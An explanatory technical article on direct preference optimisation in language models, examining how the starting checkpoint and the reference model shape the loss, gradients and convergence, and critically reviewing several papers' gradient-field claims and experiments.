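# How the starting checkpoint affects where direct preference optimisation converges in language models

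## DPO, its starting checkpoint and its reference model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one, as judged by a person or another model. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-reward responses. DPO needs only one loss function and ordinary gradient descent, and the model does not have to generate text during training.

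DPO almost always starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training to imitate example responses. A frozen copy of this starting checkpoint is usually also the reference model in the DPO loss. Because an ordinary training run uses the same checkpoint for both, the effects of the starting point are easy to confuse with the effects of the reference model.

### How a model scores a whole response

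A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a complete response $y$ is the product of these, in the notation of Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

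Here $\pi$ is the model as a probability distribution (called a policy in the literature), $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. A 200-token response whose tokens each had probability 0.5 has a probability of about $10^{-60}$, so researchers use logarithms, which turn the product of token probabilities into a sum. The log-probability of that response is about −139. Longer responses have more negative terms in the sum, so a difference in log-probability between two responses partly reflects their lengths.

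SFT adjusts the model's weights to raise the log-probability of good example responses. The examples show what to imitate and carry no information about what to avoid. A preference pair adds that. It consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing"). The usual statistical account of how such choices arise is the Bradley–Terry model, which supposes that each response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that

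$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 2 wins with probability 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, and the DPO derivation relies on this.

### The objective and its optimum

RLHF and DPO share one objective. It asks for high reward and charges a price for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

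$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from $\pi$. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the same responses, which is zero only when the two models agree. The positive number $\beta$ (beta) sets how strongly this divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a learned reward is reliable only near the responses it was trained on, and without the penalty a model can collapse onto a few high-reward answers.

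This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns it into minimising the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log\big[\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$. The quantity in square brackets does not sum to one over all responses, but dividing it by its own sum $Z(x)$ makes it a proper distribution, $\pi^*$. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi^*$, plus a constant. It reaches zero when $\pi$ equals

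$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The target is therefore the reference model, reweighted by reward. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards 0, 1 and 2, and beta is 1. If the reference model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the optimum is roughly 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. If the reference probabilities are reversed to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, with the same rewards and beta, the optimum is roughly 0.02, 0.15 and 0.83. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero whatever its reward, which is why Rafailov and colleagues assume in their theorems that the reference model gives every response some probability.

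The derivation lets $\pi$ be any distribution over responses. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call this the tabular assumption. A tabular model has one free parameter, a logit, for each complete response, and converts the logits to probabilities with a softmax. It can change any response's logit without changing the others. No real language model is close to tabular, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{50}$ responses of just ten tokens, and a network must compute all their probabilities from far fewer shared weights. The tabular model is still useful because exact statements about DPO can often be made only for it.

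### From the optimum to the loss

Taking logarithms of the optimum and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term would be hopeless to compute, since $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. It depends only on the prompt, however, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. DPO then puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ and maximises the probability of the choices in the data. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, writes the result compactly in terms of a margin $m$:

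$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m)$$

$$m = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{the trained model's gap}} - \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}}_{\text{the reference gap}}$$

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so each gap is one model's log-probability for the chosen response minus its log-probability for the rejected one. Training minimises the average of $\mathcal{L}$ over all pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the loss as comparing how far the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses have shifted relative to the reference model. The loss rewards a relative shift towards the chosen response, but does not directly measure whether the model now gives that response the higher probability.

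How hard each pair pulls depends on the marginal gradient, the derivative of the loss on one pair with respect to its margin:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial m} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m)$$

DPO scales each preference pair's gradient by a factor that is close to beta when the margin is very negative, half of beta when it is zero, and close to zero when it is large and positive.

### Two roles for one checkpoint

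The checkpoint is part of the loss function when it serves as the reference model. Using a different reference model changes the loss at every setting of the weights and moves the target $\pi^*$, as the three-response example showed. The checkpoint's other role, supplying the initial weights, determines where descent starts but does not change the loss function.

The starting checkpoint and the reference model are easy to separate in code. *Direct Preference Optimization* includes a few lines of loss code in which the reference model appears only as a list of log-probabilities, one for each response. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a set-up that computes these with the initial model, in a single pass over all pairs before the first update, so no second model stays in memory. For each pair, the loss uses only the difference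 between the two reference log-probabilities, the reference gap. A developer could start training from one checkpoint and compute the stored log-probabilities with another.

How much the reference model and the initial weights each matter depends on the kind of model. Gopalan and colleagues show that if the model class can express the true reward, then in the limit of unlimited comparisons, the policy that minimises the DPO loss also optimises the RLHF objective. A tabular model meets that condition. If its data also compare all the responses, the reference helps determine where training converges, and the initial weights affect only how it gets there. This is not guaranteed for real networks or finite datasets, so the initial weights can also affect where training converges.

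Rafailov and colleagues used the SFT model as both the starting checkpoint and the reference model "whenever available", because DPO's derivation assumes that preference pairs are sampled from the reference model, and public preference datasets usually come from an SFT model. Where no such model existed, they advised fine-tuning a substitute on the chosen responses alone, to reduce the mismatch between the reference and the unknown model behind the data. They did this for the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 dialogues with responses from an unidentified language model. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model with no dialogue training, on the chosen responses and ran DPO from there. This was sensible advice, but they did not test DPO from the original Pythia model, so the paper does not measure how much the fine-tuning step contributed.

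Recent models still use this arrangement. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose reasoning versions go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and reports gains at each stage. Its successor, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), also uses DPO for its 7-billion-parameter instruction model, making one pass over 259,922 pairs after SFT on about 2.15 million examples.

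The beta of 5 listed in Olmo Hybrid is on a different scale from the default of 0.1 used by Rafailov and colleagues. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer* explains that the Olmo variant of the loss divides each response's log-ratio to the reference by the response's length. For a pair of 500-token responses, a beta of 5 in this variant corresponds to 0.01 in the original loss.

### Every pair starts from the same place

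When the same checkpoint is both the starting point and the reference model, the trained model's gap equals the reference gap on every pair before the first update, so the margin is zero. The loss is then $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, about 0.693, and the marginal gradient is $-\beta/2$, or −0.05 at the default beta of 0.1. Dividing the log-ratios by length leaves the margin and loss unchanged, because the log-ratios are all zero, and only changes the scale of beta.

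That calculation does not depend on the checkpoint's quality. Suppose the checkpoint favours the chosen response by 20 units of log-probability on one pair and the rejected response by the same amount on another. Both pairs start with a loss of 0.693 and the same gradient with respect to the margin. A carefully fine-tuned model and a network of random weights would also start with identical values. Gopalan and colleagues express this through the implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is zero for every response at the start. DPO therefore begins by giving the two responses in each pair equal probability of being preferred.

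Kruzhilov checked part of this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the HelpSteer3 preference data at four values of beta and recording the average size of the gradient per weight at the first logged step. If the marginal gradient is $-\beta/2$, that size should grow in proportion to beta. The recorded gradient divided by beta stayed constant to within about 2% over a twentyfold range of beta, at roughly 0.0082 to 0.0084 in the reported values. The experiment used only one checkpoint, so it confirms the factor of beta but does not compare good checkpoints with bad ones. The marginal gradient alone does not determine the constant, which also depends on how this network's log-probabilities respond to its weights on this data, so another checkpoint would presumably give a different value.

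### What the checkpoint can still change

If the starting loss and the starting marginal gradient are the same for every checkpoint, the checkpoint must affect where DPO converges through something else, for which there are three candidates.

The reference gap is the difference between the log-probabilities that the reference model assigns to the chosen and rejected responses. It cancels out of the DPO margin at the start of training, but it determines how large the margin must grow before the model prefers the chosen response. This makes it decisive for pairs that the checkpoint ranks in the wrong order.

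Another is the pair of gradients that turn a pull on the margin into a change of weights. At the start, the gradient of the loss on one pair is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

Only the bracket depends on the checkpoint; the factor in front is the same for all of them. Gopalan and colleagues collect such gradients, one for each response, into a matrix and show that, for small movements, it determines which implicit rewards the model can express. Their smallest example has three responses and a single weight $\theta$, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Starting from $\theta = 0$, any small change that raises the probability of the first response lowers that of the second by the same proportion. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so the second response is the best, but most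 of the data compare the first with the third. DPO raises the probability of the first response above that of the third, which also makes the best response less likely. Average reward ends up below that of the starting model, even with unlimited comparisons drawn exactly from the true rewards. The example is artificial, and the analysis holds for large beta, where the model stays near its start. Large networks have far more than one weight, but still far fewer weights than possible responses.

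A tabular model has no such entanglement, because the gap between two log-probabilities is the difference between two logits. The gradient of that gap is +1 on the chosen logit and −1 on the rejected one at every checkpoint, so results from tabular models don't capture this influence of the initial weights.

The last candidate is the probability of all the other responses, which do not appear in the loss. Raising or lowering the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same amount leaves the margin, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Any total probability the pair loses must go to responses outside it. In a tabular model with a single pair for the prompt, those outside responses keep exactly the same relative probabilities as in the starting checkpoint. In a neural network, their relative probabilities can change too, because they share weights with the pair.

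## The gradient field over the two response probabilities

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, were the first to use a gradient field to explain DPO's dependence on SFT. They treated the loss on one preference pair as a function of the two response probabilities and examined the direction of gradient descent at each point. They wanted to explain two problems reported in earlier experiments: models with poor SFT do badly after DPO, and DPO teaches models to avoid bad responses more readily than to produce good ones. Their derivatives are correct, and several later papers reuse them, but the analysis leaves out the network's weights and every response outside the pair, and it does not explain why one starting checkpoint works better than another.

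### The ratio plane

The two numbers are the factors by which training has changed the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response:

$$x_1 = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

If $x_1$ is 2, the trained model gives the chosen response twice the probability that the reference model gives it. The ratio plane has $x_1$ on its horizontal axis and $x_2$ on its vertical axis. The margin $m$ is $\log x_1 - \log x_2$, so the loss on one pair becomes

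$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(\beta m) = -\log \frac{x_1^{\beta}}{x_1^{\beta} + x_2^{\beta}}$$

The derivatives follow from the chain rule. The marginal gradient is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, and in the new variables $\sigma(-\beta m)$ equals $x_2^{\beta}/(x_1^{\beta} + x_2^{\beta})$. The margin changes at a rate of $1/x_1$ as $x_1$ grows and $-1/x_2$ as $x_2$ grows. Multiplying gives the two partial derivatives:

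$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{x_1}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{x_2}$$

Gradient descent moves against these signs, so it pushes $x_1$ up and $x_2$ down. Dividing the size of the first derivative by the size of the second leaves

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x_1}{\partial \mathcal{L}/\partial x_2}\right| = \frac{x_2}{x_1}$$

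At the point (1, 1), with beta at 0.1, the derivatives for the chosen and rejected responses are −0.05 and +0.05. If training then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the derivatives at (2, 0.5) are about −0.023 and +0.093, so the derivative for the rejected response is four times as large in magnitude as the one for the chosen response. The factor they share, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, falls only from 0.05 to 0.0465. Nearly all of the change in the derivatives comes from dividing that factor by 2 for the chosen response and by 0.5 for the rejected one.

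The ratio $x_2/x_1$ is below 1 only for preference pairs with a positive margin, although Feng and colleagues state that it is below 1 for any pair. It equals 1 before training and exceeds 1 for any pair whose margin training has pushed below zero. If the margin keeps growing, the ratio tends to zero, and Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO ends up concentrating on the rejected response and neglecting the chosen one. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (2024) adopts the same ratio and conclusion for models that handle images as well as text.

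### What each corner is supposed to predict

To relate this ratio to the quality of SFT, Feng and colleagues plotted the loss and its gradient over a square and treated different parts of it as the positions of different models after SFT. For one point near each corner, the table below gives the strength of the two pushes, calculated from the formulas above with beta at 0.1, and Feng and colleagues' prediction.

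| Corner | Example $(x_1, x_2)$ | Upward push on $x_1$ | Downward push on $x_2$ | Prediction for a checkpoint there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.555 | 0.062 | The model favours rejected responses, and DPO rapidly raises the chosen ones |
| Upper right | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.056 | 0.056 | Both are likely, and training is slow and may struggle to escape saddle points or local minima |
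| Lower right | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.049 | 0.445 | DPO quickly suppresses the rejected responses |
| Lower left | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.500 | 0.500 | Both are unlikely, and the gradient does not wholly favour raising the chosen ones |

On this account, a model with unsatisfactory SFT may start at the lower left, where it can produce neither response well, or at the upper right, where the gradient is weak. Claims about saddle points and local minima need separate support, because neither derivative is zero anywhere in the square.

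The paper's predictions are not entirely consistent. It describes a rapid rise in the probability of the chosen response for models starting at the upper left, but later warns that a model starting anywhere on the left side may raise that probability only slowly, because the gradient favours lowering $x_2$. The formulas support the warning only below the diagonal, where $x_2$ is smaller than $x_1$. The gradient alone also gives little reason to expect trouble at the lower left, where it is about nine times as strong for both probabilities as at the upper right.

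The paper reports no experiments. Its evidence that DPO is sensitive to SFT comes from other groups' work, and its conclusion leaves testing the theory to future work.

### All runs start at the same point

When the starting checkpoint is its own reference, $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal 1 for every pair before the first update, regardless of the quality of its SFT. The four corners therefore cannot represent four kinds of starting checkpoint.

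Feng and colleagues set both reference probabilities to 1 in their figure, so its axes show raw probabilities and checkpoints start at different positions. They justify this by noting that the reference probabilities are constants and can only stretch or compress the plot. This is correct about the plot's shape, but each checkpoint stretches the plot by a different amount, and this stretching gives every checkpoint the same starting point.

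The paper's figure does fit training with a loss that has no reference model, and a footnote describes the simplification in those terms. Without a reference, the starting margin is the checkpoint's own log-probability gap between the two responses. If beta is 0.1 and the checkpoint favours the rejected response by 20 units of log-probability, the marginal gradient starts at −0.088. If it favours the chosen response by the same amount, the gradient starts at −0.012. A reference-free method is therefore sensitive to the checkpoint from the first step in a way that ordinary DPO, which subtracts the reference gap, is not.

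In *SGDPO*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeat the claim about SFT and build a new training method on the same derivatives. They also compare starting models, which the original paper did not. They ran DPO on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2 7B with the same preference data, and the implicit reward curves differed widely during training. This is evidence that the starting model matters. But if each model served as its own reference, as is usual, all four runs began at (1, 1), so the gradient field on the ratio plane cannot explain the differences.

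### Raw probabilities leave most of the square empty

The argument might work if the loss kept the reference model and positions were measured in raw probabilities. At the start of ordinary DPO, the derivatives of the loss with respect to the trained model's probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, $P_w$ and $P_l$, are $-\beta/(2P_w)$ and $\beta/(2P_l)$, which differ between checkpoints.

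Two different complete responses to a prompt are mutually exclusive, so their raw probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. This rules out every point above the line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). A checkpoint at (0.9, 0.9), for example, would need a total probability of at least 1.8. No model can therefore be in the upper right corner, where weak gradients were supposed to explain slow training after poor SFT.

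The length of real responses pushes checkpoints towards the opposite corner. If a model assigns a 200-token response an average natural log-probability of −0.5 per token, the probability of the whole response is $e^{-100}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. A worse checkpoint that averages −1 per token gives it a probability of $e^{-200}$.

These figures are realistic. *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2025) reports log-probabilities for two sizes of Baichuan2, a bilingual Chinese and English model. In one dataset of mathematics problems, the 33-billion-parameter version wrote all the chosen responses. Its negative log-probability on those responses averaged 0.36 nats per token, compared with 0.92 for the 13-billion-parameter version. For a 200-token response, these averages give probabilities of about $10^{-31}$ and $10^{-80}$. On a plot of raw probabilities, both models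 would sit at the lower left corner with no visible distance between them.

Very short answers are an exception. A model choosing between "yes" and "no" might give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, well inside the square. Most preference data for chat models contain much longer responses, for which good and bad checkpoints appear in the same place in the figure.

### The asymmetry depends on the coordinates

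What remains is the ratio $x_2/x_1$ and the claim that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones. This too depends on the choice of variables. If the logarithms of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the variables instead, the chain rule multiplies each derivative by $x_1$ or $x_2$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log x_1} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log x_2} = +\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

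The gradients of the loss with respect to $\log x_1$ and $\log x_2$ are equal and opposite at every point of the plane. So are the gradients with respect to the log-probabilities, which differ from $\log x_1$ and $\log x_2$ only by constants. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, acknowledge this, describing the gradients with respect to log-probabilities as "balanced by construction". They defend using the gradients with respect to the raw probabilities, arguing that these reflect how fast the two probabilities change during training.

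Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights, or the logits in a tabular model, and so changes the probabilities only indirectly. In *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) worked out the resulting change for a softmax over complete responses. They assumed that the gradients of different logits are about equally large and nearly orthogonal, which makes the model behave like a tabular one. For a single pair, one step raises the chosen logit by a small amount $s$ and lowers the rejected logit by the same amount. The softmax then renormalises, which subtracts $s(P_w - P_l)$ from every log-probability.

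Suppose the chosen response has probability 0.2 and the rejected one 0.05. Per unit of $s$, the changes are as follows.

| Response | Probability | Change in log-probability | Change in raw probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.20 | +0.85 | +0.17 |
| Rejected | 0.05 | −1.15 | −0.0575 |
| All others together | 0.75 | −0.15 | −0.1125 |

With equal reference probabilities, the ratio of derivatives is 0.05/0.2, so the derivative for the rejected response is four times as large as that for the chosen response. Yet the probability of the chosen response rises about three times as fast as that of the rejected response falls. The claim gets the direction wrong, and not only for these numbers. In the tabular model with one pair, the rise exceeds the fall by $s(P_w - P_l)(1 - P_w - P_l)$, which is positive whenever the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one and other responses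 have some probability.

Log-probabilities do show an asymmetry in the expected direction, since the rejected response's log-probability falls 1.35 times as fast as the chosen one's rises. But this asymmetry comes from renormalisation and disappears for long responses. When both probabilities are around $e^{-100}$, the term $P_w - P_l$ is negligible and the two log-probabilities change by equal amounts in opposite directions.

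The same calculation can be done for long responses at (2, 0.5), where the derivatives were −0.023 for $x_1$ and +0.093 for $x_2$. A tabular model taking a small step moves $x_1$ up at a rate of 0.093 and $x_2$ down at a rate of 0.023, so the two magnitudes are swapped. On the figure, the arrow points mostly downwards while the model moves mostly to the right. A derivative with respect to a raw probability measures the effect of adding a fixed amount to it, and for an unlikely response that amount is a very large relative change. A low probability therefore makes the derivative large, and it also makes the probability slow to change in absolute terms.

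A neural network does not restore the asymmetry that the formula suggests. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{P_w}\,\nabla_\theta P_w + \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)}{P_l}\,\nabla_\theta P_l$$

and $\nabla_\theta P$ is equal to $P\,\nabla_\theta \log P$, so each division by a probability cancels. The weights never receive the factor that produced the ratio $x_2/x_1$. *InfoPO* (2025) argues that a rejected response with vanishing probability causes a very large update to the parameters, but the gradient of that probability shrinks in proportion and removes the effect. An appendix to *3D-Properties* reaches much the same result token by token, finding that the gradients on the logits of the chosen and rejected responses have the same scale.

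### Attempts to restore the balance

If the imbalance in raw probabilities were holding DPO back, removing more of it should help more. Chen and colleagues tried to remove it by multiplying the chosen response's beta by $x_1/x_2$, treating this ratio as a constant at each step. In the version they tested, they computed the ratio from average log-probabilities per token and capped the multiplier at 2. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with 16 combinations of learning rate and beta for each method.

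On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares responses, Chen and colleagues' best run won 46.1% of comparisons against 44.5% for the best DPO run, with a reported standard deviation of 1.8 points. After a correction for response length, the figures were 48.3% and 46.4%, and the new method led in 13 of the 16 combinations. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult technical questions, it scored slightly lower than DPO, at 41.5% against 42.9%. The gain is small at best, and it was obtained with the cap in place, whereas exact balance would require removing the cap. When they raised the cap with beta fixed at 0.01, the length-corrected win rate fell from 44.2% at a cap of 2 to 38.4% at 5 and 34.9% at 10. They attribute the decline to instability from amplified gradients, which would be expected if the correction unbalances the quantities that actually reach the weights.

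Ma and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. Full balance would require multiplying the chosen response's gradient by $P_w/P_l$, but they found that this often made the gradient too large for stable training. If the two responses' log-probabilities differ by 20, the multiplier would be about 500 million. One of their milder corrections raised the average reward from 4.28 to 5.40 on a synthetic problem with 20 prompts and 20 responses, but did slightly worse than DPO when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for helpfulness and harm.

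The final method did considerably better on SafeRLHF, raising the helpfulness score from −0.69 to 0.78 and lowering the harm score from −1.94 to −4.13. But it weights the two responses by the ratio of their log-probabilities, which usually gives each a weight near one half and so leaves the raw-probability imbalance almost unchanged. It also roughly halves the effective beta. The improvement may be real, but it is poor evidence that the imbalance caused the problem.

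### What the experiments add

Yan and colleagues start from the same gradient, written in raw probabilities. As $P_l$ approaches zero with beta below 1, the derivative for the chosen response tends to zero and the one for the rejected response tends to infinity. They therefore predict that the probability of rejected responses will drop sharply, that training will lose control over the chosen ones, and that probability will drift towards responses outside the data. The cancellation above also applies to this reasoning. Their experiments are more informative because they varied the starting probabilities and recorded the results.

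The first set of experiments used a toy model, a small neural network that assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four of the responses appear in the data as chosen, four as rejected, and two never appear. Yan and colleagues set the initial probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses each to either 0.12, to imitate on-policy data (pairs sampled from the model being trained), or 0.02, to imitate off-policy data (pairs from another source). When both started at 0.12, the probability of the best response rose to about 0.6 and relatively little probability shifted to the unseen responses, while the other three combinations did worse.

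All four runs started at (1, 1) on the ratio plane, so they show that the initial probabilities can affect the outcome even when the starting position on that plane is the same. It is less clear which probabilities were responsible, because lowering those of the responses in the data also raised those of the unseen responses. If the eight responses in the data start at 0.02 each, the two unseen ones must start with 0.84 between them, compared with 0.04 in the best case.

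In the toy runs, the probability of the chosen responses rose at first and then fell. In a tabular model trained on these pairs with small steps, the chosen response could only become more likely, because each prompt has one response that always wins. This difference suggests that the decline comes from the weights that the network shares between prompts and responses. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a more extreme toy case in which the probabilities of both responses converge to zero.

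For the full-sized models, Yan and colleagues built four datasets from the same source of mathematics problems. The chosen responses came from either Baichuan2-33B or the solutions supplied with the problems, and the rejected responses came from either Baichuan2-33B or a weaker 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained the 13B and 33B versions of Baichuan2 for one pass with beta at 0.1. The table gives the change in average log-probability per token over training and the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks. Before DPO, that share was 32.2% for the 13B model and 44.5% for the 33B model.

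| Source of chosen / rejected | 13B: chosen | 13B: rejected | 13B: full marks | 33B: chosen | 33B: rejected | 33B: full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 / Baichuan2 | −0.050 | −0.059 | 37.1% | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% |
| Dataset / Baichuan2 | +0.051 | −0.306 | 32.9% | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% |
| Baichuan2 / Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 28.3% | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% |
| Dataset / Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 26.8% | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% |

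In seven of the eight runs, the log-probability of the rejected responses moved further than that of the chosen ones. The part of the original claim that still holds is that DPO often suppresses rejected responses more than it promotes chosen ones. This is true even when the changes are measured in log-probabilities, where the loss has gradients of equal size for both responses.

The ratio of the raw probabilities does not reliably predict whether training will mainly lower the probability of the rejected responses or raise that of the chosen ones. With dataset solutions as the chosen responses and Baichuan2's own answers as the rejected ones, the 13B and 33B models both initially gave the rejected responses a much higher probability per token. Training then mainly lowered the probability of the rejected responses in the 13B model, but mainly raised that of the chosen responses in the 33B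 model.

Yan and colleagues attribute the success of the Baichuan2-only data to the slow decline in the probability of its rejected responses. That fits the first row of the table but not the other three. Among those, the 13B model got its best score with the steepest decline, and the 33B model scored higher with a drop of 0.078 than with 0.073. The 13B model's result is also only loosely on-policy, because the 33B model wrote the responses. The gain on the 33B model itself was 3 percentage points.

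A loss that pushes equally on two log-probabilities can still move them by different amounts, because the network determines how each responds. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights. After a small step of plain gradient descent on one pair, the changes are

$$\Delta \log P_w \approx s\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log P_l \approx -s\,\big(\|g_l\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

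When $g_l$ is longer than $g_w$, the log-probability of the rejected response falls by more than that of the chosen response rises. If the two gradients overlap strongly enough, the chosen response's log-probability also falls (likelihood displacement). The gradients' lengths and overlap depend on the checkpoint's weights and the responses in the data, so two checkpoints that start at the same point on the ratio plane can move in different directions.

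## Flat regions and slow progress

A flat region is one where the gradient is so small that training hardly moves the model, even though the gradient may never be exactly zero. For one preference pair, the chain rule splits the length of the gradient into three factors, which Kruzhilov uses to work out where DPO slows down:

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\| = \beta \times \sigma(-\beta m) \times g, \qquad g = \|\nabla_\theta m\|$$

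The last factor, $g$, measures how strongly the margin responds to the weights. The gradient becomes small if beta is small, if the margin is already so large that the sigmoid is close to zero, or if the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses are almost equal and so nearly cancel in $g$.

The developer sets beta, and the sigmoid equals one half for every checkpoint at the first update, so only $g$ can make one checkpoint slower to train than another at that point. The slow corner that Feng and colleagues predicted on the ratio plane came from dividing by a large raw probability, and there is no such division here.

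### A small beta

Lowering beta weakens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which should let the model move further. But beta also multiplies the gradient, so lowering it shortens every step if the learning rate stays fixed.

Kruzhilov models the result with a tolerance $\tau$, and assumes that training on a pair effectively stops once the size of its marginal gradient falls to $\tau$. Setting the two equal and solving for the margin gives

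$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m) = \tau \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; 1 + e^{\beta m} = \frac{\beta}{\tau} \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; m^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

The stopping margin $m^*$ is zero when $\beta = 2\tau$. At or below that value of $\beta$, the marginal gradient starts at $\beta/2$, which is no larger than the tolerance $\tau$, so the model predicts no progress. Kruzhilov calls this range the dead zone.

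Above the dead zone, the stopping margin first rises with beta and then falls. Setting the derivative of $m^*$ to zero, with $v = \beta/\tau - 1$, gives $\log v = 1 + 1/v$. The solution is $v \approx 3.59$, so the margin peaks at a beta of about $4.6\tau$. With a tolerance of 0.0006, for example, the dead zone ends at a beta of 0.0012, and the stopping margin is about 460 at the peak, 275 at a beta of 0.01 and 51 at a beta of 0.1.

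The tolerance stands for the noise in the updates, the decay of the learning rate and the limited length of training, not for a property of the loss. In Kruzhilov's derivation it equals $\varepsilon/(\eta g^2)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise in the margin from one step to the next and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate therefore halves the width of the dead zone. A checkpoint with a larger $g$ would also have a narrower dead zone if the noise were the same.

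Kruzhilov tested these predictions with the same HelpSteer3 runs in which the initial gradient grew in proportion to beta. The runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), five random seeds and six passes over the data. The final KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.04 per token at a beta of 0.0005 to 0.35 at 0.001 and 0.83 at 0.002, then fell to 0.54 at 0.01, so the distance the model moved was not proportional to beta.

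In a wider sweep with one to five seeds per value, the peak was between 0.0025 and 0.003. The table shows some of the sweep's results on held-out pairs, next to the stopping margin for a tolerance of 0.000637.

| Beta | KL per token | Mean margin | Predicted stopping margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 | 16 | none (dead zone) |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 28 | none (dead zone) |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 | 429 |
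| 0.01 | 0.54 | 75 | 269 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 29 | 103 |
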